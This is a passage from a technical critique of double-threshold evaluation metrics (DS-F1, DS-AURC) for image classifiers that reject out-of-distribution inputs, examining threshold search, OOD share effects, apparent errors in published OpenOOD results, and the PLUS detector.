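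4. Keep the highest F1.

For DS-AURC, the search runs over the same kind of grid and records the coverage and risk of each pair of thresholds. It then divides the coverage range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins, keeps the lowest risk in each bin and integrates the result numerically.

Li and colleagues give no values for T or K in the paper, though both affect the result. A coarse grid can miss the best pair, which makes DS-F1 too low. Wide bins can make DS-AURC too low, because each bin counts only the lowest risk in its range. Grouping the six coverage levels in the example into three bins of two gives lowest risks of 0, 0 and 0.2, which reduces the average from 0.089 to 0.067 with no change to the scores.

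The published figures give a rough idea of this effect. When MSP serves as both scores, the second threshold adds nothing, so the single-score and double-score results should be identical. The F1 figures are identical, but on CIFAR-100, DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000) is 0.2 lower than AURC for near-OOD sets and 0.5 lower for far-OOD sets. Gains of that size could come from the calculation alone.

### Rectangles and lines

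On a graph with one score on each axis, a rule with two thresholds accepts images in a rectangle in the corner where both scores are high, while a threshold on a weighted sum accepts images on one side of a sloping line. Each rule has two settings (two thresholds, or a weight and a threshold), so neither is inherently more flexible.

Li and colleagues write that it is difficult to accept correct ID images and reject both kinds of failure using a single number. That is true of most existing scores, but two scores can be combined into one. In the worked example, adding the ID and OOD scores ranks the four correct images first, with sums of at least 1.4, while the failures have sums of at most 1.25. The F1 is again 0.8.

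The main advantage of the rectangle is that it doesn't depend on the scale of either score. If someone replaces a score with its square root or logarithm, the images stay in the same order, so a new threshold can accept exactly the same ones. A weighted sum doesn't have this property. The user can correct for a score being multiplied by ten by dividing its weight by ten, but changing the weight generally can't undo a square root or logarithm.

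Suppose the OOD score s in the example becomes exp(10s), as might happen if one program reports a density and another its logarithm. Scores of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.85 become about 7, 1,097 and 4,915. Let w be the weight on the new score. Ranking the third correct image above the first OOD image requires

0.70 + 1,097w > 0.95 + 7w, so w > 0.00023.

Ranking it above the first mislabelled image requires

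0.70 + 1,097w > 0.40 + 4,915w, so w < 0.00008.

No weight satisfies both, so the best F1 for a weighted sum falls to 0.727, the same as for the OOD score alone. Two thresholds still reach an F1 of 0.8.

The line has the advantage when the scores are the true r and g, because it is then the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues. A rectangle can't reproduce it. Suppose the rule is to accept an image if r + 0.25g is below 0.2:

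| Image | r | g | r + 0.25g | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly doubtful | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.185 | accept |
| Slightly novel | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.170 | accept |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.275 | decline |

Any pair of thresholds that accepts the first two images must allow r up to 0.18 and g up to 0.60, so it also accepts the third. Two thresholds check each risk separately, so they can't account for two moderate risks that add up to a large one.

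Using the wrong shape of boundary may do little harm, however. Let h be g multiplied by its weight, and let ε1 be the penalty for declining an ID image. Accepting an image instead of declining it reduces the expected penalty by ε1 − r − h. Suppose ID images spread evenly over the part of the graph where r and h are low. The ideal line accepts a triangle, for a total reduction proportional to ε1³/6. On the same scale, a square with sides of length a gives a reduction of a²(ε1 − a), which peaks at 4ε1³/27 when a is 2ε1/3. The best pair of thresholds therefore achieves 8/9 of the possible reduction. Real images don't spread evenly, so the loss could be larger or smaller. Poor estimates of r and g could easily matter more than the shape of the boundary.

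### Curved boundaries and percentiles

Other rules lie between the rectangle and the line. *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification* (Xia and Bouganis, 2024) compares several on a graph with MSP on the horizontal axis and a second score on the vertical axis. MSP alone gives a vertical boundary. A weighted sum tilts the boundary everywhere, so it catches more OOD images but ranks ID errors less well. Multiplying the scores makes the rule depend on the second score's arbitrary zero point, because adding a constant to that score changes which images rank highest.

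SIRC's boundary is almost vertical where the second score is normal or high, and bends only where that score is unusually low. The rectangle has a similar shape but with a sharp corner, where the vertical edge set by MSP meets the bottom edge set by the second score.

This shape gives some protection against a bad second score. In Xia and Bouganis' tests, Residual was worse than chance at separating iNaturalist images from the ID images, with an AUROC of 40%. At a threshold that kept 95% of correctly labelled ID images, the energy score accepted 31.7% of the iNaturalist images, while ViM, which adds Residual to the energy score, accepted 57.0%. Residual did far less harm in SIRC. Softmax entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread across the classes, accepted 28.0% by itself and 28.5% when SIRC combined it with Residual. Two thresholds can offer the same protection if the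 user sets a low threshold for the weak score. But the user has to know that the score is weak, and might not find out until the classifier receives iNaturalist images.

Another way to deal with scale is to convert the novelty score to a percentile before combining it with the other score. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026), in *GPify*, estimate how common an image's features are in the training distribution, and then find the share of ID images with features at least as unusual. For a classifier with two classes, their confidence score is

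(p − ½) × percentile + ½,

where p is the classifier's probability for a class. If p is 0.95 but only 2% of ID images are as unusual, confidence falls to 0.51, close to a coin toss. The percentile, like a threshold, depends only on the order of the novelty scores. But ID images have percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the formula also changes the confidence of quite ordinary images. An image with a percentile of 0.5 and the same p gets 0.73. SIRC and the rectangle leave such images almost untouched.

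### Choosing a pair for deployment

Neither joint metric determines which pair of thresholds a user should deploy. The pair with the best F1 may be too lenient, and DS-AURC uses a different pair at each coverage. An image accepted at 60% coverage might be rejected at 70% if the best pair at 70% has a lower threshold on one score and a higher threshold on the other. This can't happen with a fixed weighted sum of the two scores, because lowering its threshold only adds images.

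One option is to set a limit on risk and test each pair against it. *ShiftGuard* describes a method called Learn then Test, which treats the choice of a rule from a grid as a series of hypothesis tests. The user would use a calibration sample to test the hypothesis that a pair's risk is above the limit, and would choose only among pairs for which the test rejects it, after allowing for the number of tests. The chosen pair's risk is then within the limit with high probability. This guarantee holds only if deployment resembles the calibration sample, including its OOD images, so it wouldn't cover a new kind of outlier.

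### Single and double scores on OpenOOD

Li and colleagues tested their metrics on the OpenOOD sets for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and averaged the results of three runs. For ImageNet, they used DeiT-B, a vision transformer, to compare scores. They also fine-tuned a larger transformer, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, for 20 epochs to compare training methods, including their own, SURE+.

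The main comparison always uses MSP as the ID score and varies the OOD score. Any settings an OOD score needs are chosen on validation images by their AUROC for OOD detection, which favours performance on OOD detection alone rather than on the joint task.

Each cell below gives the near-OOD result followed by the far-OOD result. F1 is a percentage, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000. "Alone" means the OOD score is the system's only score.

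| ID set | OOD score | F1 alone | DS-F1 with MSP | AURC alone | DS-AURC with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 67.4 / 57.0 | 67.4 / 57.0 | 203 / 368 | 202 / 368 |
| CIFAR-100 | KNN | 67.1 / 57.5 | 67.7 / 58.3 | 221 / 347 | 197 / 335 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViM | 59.9 / 55.1 | 67.5 / 58.9 | 271 / 359 | 198 / 321 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram | 53.2 / 46.1 | 67.4 / 59.2 | 536 / 549 | 201 / 313 |
| ImageNet | MSP | 70.6 / 79.1 | 70.6 / 79.1 | 241 / 98 | 241 / 98 |
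| ImageNet | KNN | 67.9 / 77.8 | 70.6 / 79.1 | 261 / 103 | 229 / 79 |
| ImageNet | ViM | 68.2 / 77.9 | 70.6 / 79.2 | 300 / 140 | 232 / 82 |
| ImageNet | Gram | 64.9 / 73.5 | 70.6 / 79.1 | 488 / 425 | 241 / 97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that double scoring consistently beats single scoring. Much of the large gain over each OOD score alone comes from adding MSP. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, adding MSP raises Gram's F1 from 53.2% to 67.4%, the same F1 that MSP achieves alone. It is fairer to compare the double score with the better of its two components. By that standard, the largest F1 gain in the table is about 2 percentage points, for Gram on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

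Gram is the worst of the four when used alone, but has the best far-OOD results on CIFAR-100 when paired with MSP. A single score has to rank every image well, whereas a second score is useful if it has one threshold that removes many OOD images and few correctly classified ones. This supports the main argument of Li and colleagues, because an OOD benchmark based on AUROC would have ranked Gram near the bottom. On ImageNet, however, adding Gram changes almost nothing.

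On ImageNet, adding KNN lowers the far-OOD AURC by about a fifth, from 98 to 79, but barely changes F1. This is probably because F1 is measured at one lenient setting, while AURC also covers strict settings, where a few OOD images with very high MSP can make up most of the accepted failures.

The size of the drop also depends on the network. With ReAct as the OOD score, the far-OOD figure on ImageNet falls by 5% for DeiT-B (from 98 to 93) and by 18% for DINOv3 with standard fine-tuning (from 48 to 39).

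The comparison also includes SIRC and the plug-in rule from Narasimhan and colleagues. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, the AURC is 321 for two thresholds on MSP and ViM, 350 for the best version of SIRC, and 357 for the best plug-in rule. On the near-OOD sets, all three are between 198 and 199.

This doesn't show that a rectangle is better than a line or a curve. SIRC and the plug-in rule use Residual or the L1 norm as the second score, and Li and colleagues report no results for two thresholds with the same pairs. The combined scores also have fixed constants or weights, while the search for two thresholds can adjust both thresholds. A direct test would give every rule the same two scores and the same freedom to tune its parameters. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* includes a fast algorithm for finding the best weight and threshold, so this test would be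 practical.

### The choice of ID score

Li and colleagues also tried ReAct and ViM as the ID score on CIFAR-100. The table gives the far-OOD results for DS-F1.

| OOD score | MSP as ID score | ReAct as ID score | ViM as ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.03 | 57.03 | 46.61 |
| ReAct | 58.44 | 58.02 | 46.60 |
| ViM | 58.94 | 55.03 | 46.56 |

They conclude that methods designed for OOD detection make poor ID scores and that MSP is the most stable choice. The first conclusion doesn't follow from these figures, because an image has to pass both thresholds and it makes no difference which score is called "ID". MSP with ViM should therefore give the same DS-F1 in either arrangement, but the table lists 58.94 and 46.61.

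The problem is probably in the search for thresholds. With ReAct as the ID score, each result is almost the same as with the OOD score alone, as if every image had passed the ReAct threshold. That would happen if the code tried only ID thresholds between 0 and 1, the range that Li and colleagues use in their proofs. MSP always lies in that range, but ReAct uses the energy score, which for 100 classes is at least 4.6 higher than the average logit, so nearly every image would pass. Quantile thresholds, which the published algorithm specifies for both scores, would avoid the problem. The main comparison should be unaffected because its ID score is always MSP.

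## Whether a higher joint score means a more reliable classifier

DS-F1 or DS-AURC can improve because of the test rather than the classifier. The search picks its thresholds on the same images that it scores, and the score depends on how many OOD images the test set contains. Errors in the search can also change the score.

### An improvement that has to happen

Li and colleagues find that double scoring beats single scoring on every dataset, and they take this as evidence that the two metrics work. But when the search chooses thresholds on the test images, two scores can't do worse than one. Let F(s, t) be the F1 when the OOD threshold is s and the ID threshold is t, and let s₀ be the lowest OOD score of any test image. Every image passes s₀, so F(s₀, t) is the F1 of the ID score alone. Therefore

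DS-F1 is the maximum of F(s, t) over all values of s and t. Fixing s at s₀ gives the F1 of the ID score alone, so DS-F1 is always at least as high as the best F1 of the ID score alone.

The first maximum is taken over every rule in the second and many more. The same argument applies to the OOD score. For DS-AURC, the pairs that use s₀ include every rule based on the ID score alone, so the lowest risk at any coverage can't be higher than the risk of using the ID score alone at that coverage.

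Li and colleagues give a similar proof and describe the result as a performance guarantee. The result holds only for the images used to set the thresholds. A pair of thresholds that is best on those images can perform worse than a single threshold on other images.

Even a meaningless second score can improve the result on the test images. In the earlier example with eight images, the best rule using the ID score alone accepted four correct images and two OOD images, for an F1 of 0.667. If the second score is a random number, there is a one in three chance that an OOD image gets the lowest number of those six, and rejecting that image raises F1 to at least 0.727. The random score cannot make the result worse.

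Such luck adds very little in a test with tens of thousands of images. A more serious problem is that the double score can hide a bad component. A random ranking's expected risk at every coverage is the share of failures in the whole test set. For the ImageNet network in the main comparison, that share is 61% with SSB-hard and 28% with NINCO, so a random score would have an average AURC of about 442 (times 1,000) across the two. Gram has an AURC of 488 and GradNorm 532, both worse than random. Yet when paired with MSP, each has a DS-AURC of 241, the same as MSP alone.

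### Thresholds fixed in advance

Li and colleagues also report one experiment in which two scores could have performed worse than one. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, and applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with MNIST digits. The last two columns show the best F1 with thresholds chosen on that test mixture, and how much lower F1 is with the transferred thresholds.

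| Score | F1 on the CIFAR-10 mixture | F1 on MNIST, same thresholds | F1 on MNIST, best thresholds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 | 2.8 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Using both scores still gives the best result with the thresholds from CIFAR-10. This is better evidence for double scoring than the main comparison, because the proof doesn't guarantee this result. But the gain over ReAct is only 1.1 points, while carrying the thresholds over lowers the score by 5.9 points. The lead over MSP shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.6.

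Li and colleagues conclude that double scoring "reduces the gap between threshold selection and real deployment". The last column shows the opposite, since the pair's performance drops more than that of either score alone. The pair still performs best in deployment because it had a larger lead at threshold selection.

The best rules for the two mixtures also differ considerably. The best pair requires an MSP of at least 0.927 on the CIFAR-10 mixture, but only 0.371 on the MNIST mixture, where it relies mostly on ReAct. A user who tuned the system on the CIFAR-10 mixture would therefore reject many correctly labelled images that the best rule for MNIST would accept.

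The OOD share probably explains little of the loss. The best F1 with MSP on the CIFAR-10 mixture is only 31.5, so the mixture must contain at least about three OOD images for every ID image. With a smaller OOD share, accepting every image would score higher than that. If the mixture combines the 1,000 CIFAR-100 validation images in OpenOOD v1.5 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, its OOD share is 91%, close to the 89% in the MNIST test with all 70,000 digits. The main change would then be from objects to digits. The loss might be larger for a user whose OOD share also changed.

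The result also covers only one pair of OOD sets and one OOD score, and the published table gives no spread across training runs, so a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence. ReAct's thresholds are between 0 and 1, although its raw scores on 100 classes are usually larger, which suggests that Li and colleagues rescaled the scores. If they rescaled each mixture by its own lowest and highest scores, the same threshold would correspond to different raw scores in the two mixtures, and the thresholds would not have been completely fixed in advance.

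The OOD scores also benefited from tuning on validation sets that include OOD images. Zhang and colleagues introduced these sets to stop researchers from tuning on the test images, which is a clear improvement. For CIFAR-100, the validation images come from 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't appear in the test. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets. A user with no sample of OOD images might choose worse settings.

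### Best achievable performance

The main defence of the joint metrics is that they measure potential performance. Li and colleagues describe DS-F1 as the best achievable operating point and DS-AURC as an optimistic bound. The single-score F1 in their comparison also uses the best threshold on the test set, so it has the same advantage as DS-F1. AUROC doesn't fix a threshold either, and researchers still find it useful for comparing scores.

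This is a good defence when comparing two classifiers. If both networks use MSP and KNN, each gets its best pair of thresholds, and the proof doesn't determine which network scores higher. The proof matters when comparing a method that uses two scores with one that uses a single score, because the two-score method has every option that the single-score method has.

Even between classifiers, the ranking is useful only if the classifier with the higher best score also does better once a user has fixed the thresholds. In the MNIST experiment, MSP, ReAct and the pair kept the same order, but the pair lost 3.1 points more than MSP. The same losses would have reversed any lead smaller than 3.1 points, and the largest lead over MSP on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 in the main comparison is 2.1 points. The losses could be smaller on other OOD sets, but no published result shows whether they are.

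Li and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds chosen on validation data may fail when the images change. They suggest using generative models to produce artificial calibration images. That could help if the artificial images resemble the OOD images the system will receive. Every method without real OOD data has to make this assumption. A simpler step would be to publish results with carried-over thresholds alongside results with the best thresholds, for several pairs of OOD sets.

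### The score for accepting everything

An F1 figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a system with no reject option would score. Suppose a test set has N ID images and M OOD images, and the classifier's accuracy is a. A system that accepts everything has a × N true accepts, so its F1 is

F1 = 2aN / (2N + M).

No score can have a best F1 below this value. The ImageNet network in the main comparison is 81.79% accurate, and Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 ID test images. The formula gives the following results.

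| OOD set | OOD images | F1 for accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 53.0 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 76.8 |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 73.6 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 77.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 15,869 | 69.5 |

Accepting every input gives an average F1 of 64.9 on the two near-OOD sets and 73.4 on the three far-OOD sets. Li and colleagues report nearly the same values for Gram (64.87 and 73.50) and GradNorm (64.87 and 73.51). So on this network, no threshold on either score does noticeably better than accepting everything.

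If Textures has 5,160 images, the far-OOD average is 73.5, which is a slightly better match. *OpenCIL* lists 5,640 images in 47 classes, an average of 120 per class, so the smaller number would fit a version with four classes removed. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

A perfect rule has an F1 of 2a / (1 + a), which is 90.0 for this network, so all the far-OOD results for ImageNet must fall between about 73.5 and 90.0. MSP's F1 of 79.1 is only about a third of the way up that range. On the near-OOD sets, its F1 of 70.6 is less than a quarter of the way from 64.9 to 90.0.

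A classifier's accuracy affects both the highest DS-F1 it can reach and the score it would get by accepting every input. For the CIFAR-100 network, raising accuracy from 77.3% to 82% would raise the highest possible score from 87.2 to 90.1 and the near-OOD score for accepting everything from 53.2 to 56.4. A gain of about three points in DS-F1 could therefore come entirely from accuracy. The classifier would make fewer mistakes but might be no better at recognising them. Reporting accuracy alongside DS-F1 helps readers tell these improvements apart.

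### Higher near-OOD scores on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, joint scores are better for near-OOD sets than for far-OOD sets. MSP's F1, for example, is 67.4 on the near sets and 57.0 on the far ones. Li and colleagues describe this as consistent with OpenOOD. They add that progress on near-OOD images has been limited because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. But limited progress would make the near-OOD scores lower than the far-OOD scores.

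The size of the test sets is a better explanation. For a network with 77.32% accuracy and 9,000 ID images, accepting every image gives an F1 of 49.7 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and 56.7 with the 6,526 TinyImageNet images that Franc and colleagues list. The average is 53.2, the same as Li and colleagues report for Gram.

Most of the far-OOD sets are much larger. The same formula gives 58.9 for Textures, but 31.6 for SVHN and 26.9 for Places365 with 33,773 images. For MNIST, it gives 15.8 with all 70,000 digits and 49.7 with only the 10,000 test images. The far-OOD average is therefore about 33 with all of MNIST or 42 with only its test images, both well below 53.2.

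This calculation shows that large OOD sets lower F1, but it doesn't show that the far-OOD images are equally easy to detect. AUROC can test whether they are, because it doesn't depend on the OOD share. Li and colleagues report AUROC for the same type of network.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | F1, near | F1, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.8 | 79.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| KNN | 80.5 | 80.9 | 67.1 | 57.5 |
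| ReAct | 80.7 | 81.5 | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| ViM | 73.4 | 79.1 | 59.9 | 55.1 |
| Gram | 54.4 | 70.7 | 53.2 | 46.1 |

All five scores have a lower F1 on the far-OOD sets than on the near-OOD sets, although four of them separate the far-OOD sets from ID images better. The contrast is clearest for Gram, whose AUROC is 16 points higher on the far-OOD sets but whose F1 is 7 points lower. MSP's AUROC is slightly lower on the far-OOD sets, which might explain a small part of its 10-point drop in F1.

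The ImageNet results differ in the other direction for a similar reason. SSB-hard has more images than any of the far-OOD sets, which lowers the near-OOD average. Its images are also harder to detect as OOD, and a reader can't tell from the averages alone how much each factor contributes.

The OOD share may also explain two very different results on what seems to be the same test. When Li and colleagues introduce DS-F1, they compare training methods on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and the standard network scores 56.5. In the threshold experiment, the best DS-F1 for the same pair of datasets is 31.9. Using 10,000 digits in one test and 70,000 in the other could produce this gap. The tests may also have used different OOD scores.

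### How the OOD share changes the ranking

The share of OOD images in the test set can change how systems rank as well as their scores. Suppose two systems use the same classifier, which labels 8,000 of 10,000 ID images correctly, and both accept 7,600 of the correctly labelled images. System A accepts 10% of the OOD images and 1,800 of the 2,000 mislabelled ID images. System B accepts half of the OOD images but only 600 of the mislabelled ID images.

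| OOD images | OOD share | F1 of A | F1 of B | Risk of A | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 77.9 | 81.3 | 20.0% | 12.6% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 77.2 | 77.2 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74.5 | 65.5 | 26.9% | 42.4% |

Risk here is the share of accepted images that are OOD or misclassified. B would have a lower risk than A with fewer than 3,000 OOD images, the same risk at 3,000, and a higher risk above that. Researchers could therefore rank the same two systems differently depending on whether they tested on NINCO, where 12% of the images are OOD, or SVHN, where 74% are.

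*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* criticises OpenOOD for its "unrealistically high portion of OOD samples" and gives shares above 50% as an example. Most of the CIFAR-100 tests have OOD shares above 50%. On ImageNet, only SSB-hard does, and the other tests range from 11% to 26%. Even those shares would be high for many systems, though no single share is realistic for all uses.

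The share of OOD images can also change after deployment. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, note that the best accuracy of a classifier that can reject unknown images depends on how often such images occur. They argue that a system therefore needs to detect when OOD images become more common. Otherwise, a pair of thresholds that was good at first could become a poor choice even if the classifier doesn't change.

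Selective risk at a fixed true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) avoids this problem, because none of the three figures depends on the OOD share π. A user who has an estimate of the share can put it in afterwards. If R is the error rate on accepted ID images, then

F1 = 2 × TPR × (1 − R) / (1 + TPR + FPR × π/(1 − π)).

System A has a TPR of 94%, an FPR of 10% and an R of 19.1%. System B has 82%, 50% and 7.3%. If a user expects only 1% of images to be OOD, the formula gives an F1 of 78.3 for A and 83.3 for B. The user doesn't need to run a new test if the new OOD images are of the same kind as those in the original test. However, the user can't calculate these scores from a published DS-F1 alone.

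The fixed-rate approach also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the target rates, and which system does better can depend on that choice. The FPR still depends on the kind of OOD images in the test, since a system that rejects images of digits may accept images of foxes. The TPR is easier to carry over to deployment because a user can set it using only ID images.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* also lists F1 among metrics that cover only one aspect of a selective classifier. That criticism doesn't apply to DS-F1, which counts an ID image as a true accept only if its label is correct. The weakness of DS-F1 is that the test designer sets the proportions in which it combines the two kinds of failure. Reporting DS-F1 at several OOD shares, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, would keep the joint metric and let readers see whether the ranking changes. Researchers could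 do this by weighting the OOD images, without collecting new ones.

### Results that break the inequality

The proof that two scores can't do worse than one can also be used to check the published figures. Li and colleagues compared MSP, ReAct and ViM in both roles on CIFAR-100. Swapping the roles should make no difference, as the previous section explained, but the far-OOD results changed. The near-OOD results for DS-F1 show the same problem.

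| OOD score | MSP as ID score | ReAct as ID score | ViM as ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.42 | 67.42 | 47.25 |
| ReAct | 67.43 | 66.30 | 47.21 |
| ViM | 67.46 | 59.94 | 47.17 |

Pairing MSP with ViM gives a DS-F1 of 67.46 in one arrangement and 47.25 in the other. The lower figure can't be correct, because MSP alone reaches 67.42. The figure of 47.17 for ViM in both roles is also wrong. It should equal ViM's single-score F1 of 59.91, because using the same score twice adds no information.

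All three results in the last column are below 53.2, the F1 for accepting everything, so the search can't have included a threshold that lets every image pass ViM. This fits the earlier explanation that the code tried ID thresholds only between 0 and 1. ViM subtracts a feature-based term from the energy score, so its scores can be negative. Even the lowest threshold, 0, would reject all images with negative scores, including many with correct labels.

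The DS-AURC results are consistent with this explanation. With ViM as the ID score and MSP as the OOD score, the near-OOD DS-AURC is 673, compared with 198 when the roles are swapped. A random ranking would have an AURC of about 593 on these sets. ViM alone has an AURC of 271, which is far better than random, so the problem must be in how the search used it.

These results can't support the claim that OOD detection scores make poor ID scores, although ViM's low single-score F1 suggests it would be a poor choice on its own. With two thresholds, performance depends on how well the two scores work together, and the six comparisons between different scores should reduce to three.

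In the main comparison, every DS-F1 is at least as high as MSP's own, as the proof requires. Elsewhere, adding a second score to MSP sometimes makes the result slightly worse. For one of the DINOv3 networks, the near-OOD DS-F1 is 76.35 with MSP alone but 76.23 with MSP and KNN. For another, adding the Mahalanobis score worsens the DS-AURC from 156.5 to 157.2. Neither change should be possible, so the grid may have missed the setting that lets every image pass the second score.

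These errors are small, but so are many of the differences between methods. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, adding ViM to MSP raises F1 by 0.04 points, which means little if the search can be wrong by 0.1. Li and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can rerun the comparisons with quantile thresholds for both scores. They could also run each pair in both arrangements to check that the results match.

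## How much a second score helps on far-OOD and near-OOD images

Joint scores on near-OOD and far-OOD images aren't comparable, because the two groups of test sets differ in size. A fairer comparison keeps the test images fixed and measures how much adding a second score improves on MSP alone. Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement is substantial for far-OOD images but marginal for near-OOD images. Their figures support this for two of their three networks, but the third, DINOv3, improved clearly on both groups.

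### Gains over MSP on the same images

The table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for MSP alone and for the best pairing of MSP with a second score. The last column excludes the minimum DS-AURC that even a perfect score would have, which is about 28 for the CIFAR-100 network, 18 for DeiT-B and 9 for DINOv3.

| Network | OOD group | MSP alone | Best pair | Second score | Reduction | Reduction in removable part |
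|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | near | 202.4 | 196.5 | SIRC | 3% | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | far | 367.6 | 313.1 | Gram | 15% | 16% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | near | 241.4 | 226.2 | MDS | 6% | 7% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | far | 98.1 | 77.3 | MDS | 21% | 26% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | near | 168.3 | 146.4 | ReAct | 13% | 14% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | far | 48.1 | 39.3 | ReAct | 18% | 22% |

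The percentage reduction is larger on far-OOD images for all three networks, but in absolute terms DINOv3 gains more on near-OOD images. Adding ReAct lowers its average share of failures among accepted images from 16.8% to 14.6% on the near-OOD sets, or about two fewer failures per 100 accepted images. On the far-OOD sets, the share falls from 4.8% to 3.9%, or about one fewer failure per 100.

The results are similar for DS-F1. The best second score adds 0.25 points on the near sets for CIFAR-100 and 0.15 for DeiT-B, compared with 2.13 and 0.55 on the far sets. For DINOv3, the gain is larger on the near sets (1.40 points, compared with 0.95 on the far sets), but MSP also leaves more room for improvement there. A perfect rule would have a DS-F1 of 93.0 with this network, and ReAct closes 8% of the gap between MSP and that value on the near sets and 11% on the far sets.

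"Marginal" therefore fairly describes the near-OOD results for the first two networks, at least by DS-F1, but not for DINOv3. The DINOv3 result also held when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the network with eight complete training methods, including the standard one. The best second score lowered DS-AURC by 4% to 17% on near-OOD images and by 13% to 24% on far-OOD images, and the percentage reduction was larger on far-OOD images with every method.

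### Choosing the second score in advance

These gains are optimistic because they use the best second score for each test, which a user could identify only after seeing the results. There were 18 candidates for the first two networks and eight for DINOv3. The next table shows the percentage reduction in DS-AURC for a user who chose one second score beforehand. Each cell gives the near-OOD result followed by the far-OOD result.

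| Second score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DeiT-B, ImageNet | DINOv3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | 0.6 / 14.8 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| KNN | 2.5 / 8.9 | 5.0 / 19.4 | 7.0 / 0.3 |
| MDS | 0.3 / 3.4 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 8.1 / 15.9 |
| ReAct | 1.4 / 9.8 | 0.9 / 4.9 | 13.0 / 18.3 |
| ViM | 2.0 / 12.6 | 4.0 / 16.6 | 8.6 / 12.7 |

KNN helps DeiT-B a lot on far-OOD images but barely helps DINOv3 on them. ViM is never the best of the five on ImageNet, but it is the most dependable, with reductions of 2% to 9% on the near sets and 13% to 17% on the far sets. Picking ViM after seeing this table also relies on hindsight, but its range is a more realistic guide to what a user might gain than the best result in each test.

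The second threshold also contributes little to the 3% near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100. The best second score there is a version of SIRC, which already combines two signals. With one threshold and without MSP as a separate score, it has an AURC of 198.5, which achieves about two thirds of the gain.

### Why near-OOD images are harder

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, offer an explanation based on the network's features. A classifier learns some feature directions characteristic of each class. A far-OOD image mostly fails to activate the directions of its predicted class, whereas a near-OOD image activates them much as a real member of the class does.

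Suppose a classifier with a dog class receives a photograph of gravel and one of a wolf. The gravel has no fur, ears or muzzle, so its features are likely to be unusual compared with those of the training images, and KNN or ViM can then detect it even if the network is confident. The wolf has all three, and its features are close to those of dogs. No other class is a strong alternative to "dog", so the wolf's MSP may be high. A second score that measures only general novelty accepts the wolf for much the same reason that MSP does.

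Results on ImageNet fit this account. With a ResNet-50, KNN separates far-OOD images from ID images with an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On near-OOD images, KNN reaches 68.6%, compared with 76.0% for MSP. ViM also does better than MSP on far-OOD images (92.6%) and worse on near-OOD images (72.0%).

This evidence is indirect, though. Shin and Kim infer the difference in activation from how detectors perform, and they do not report measuring how strongly near-OOD and far-OOD images activate their predicted classes.

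### PLUS: looking within the predicted class

Shin and Kim's remedy, PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), measures how unusual an image is in the directions that matter most for its predicted class and adds the result to an existing detector's score. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild each image's feature vector from at most 32 directions in a dictionary of 6,144.

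The method has six steps:

1. Take the features of the ID training images, scale each feature vector to length 1, and train the sparse autoencoder on them.
2. For each class, find the 16 dictionary directions with the highest average activation on its training images.
3. Convert these 16 directions into perpendicular axes.
4. Project up to 300 training images of the class onto the axes, and record their mean and covariance.
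5. Project a new image onto the axes of its predicted class, and calculate its squared Mahalanobis distance z from the class mean.
6. Put z and the existing detector's score on a common scale, using correctly classified ID validation images, and add half of z to the detector's score.

Step 2 fixes the directions for each class because the active directions vary too much from image to image. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, two images of the same class share only about 9% of their combined active directions, so their raw activations are hard to compare.

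The covariance in step 4 matters because a class can vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Suppose dogs have a standard deviation of 3 in coat colour and 0.5 in muzzle shape. (Real feature directions rarely have such simple meanings.) A wolf that differs from the average dog by 1.5 in muzzle shape is three standard deviations away, which adds 9 to z. A dog that differs from the average by 3 in coat colour adds only 1. Euclidean distance, which ignores covariance, would rank the dog as more unusual than the wolf.

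An ablation shows that both parts are necessary. MDS++, a version of Mahalanobis distance that first scales the features to length 1, has a near-OOD AUROC of 74.7% with a ResNet-50. Adding PLUS raises this to 78.2%. The AUROC is only 74.8% if all classes share one covariance, and 74.5% with 16 random directions.

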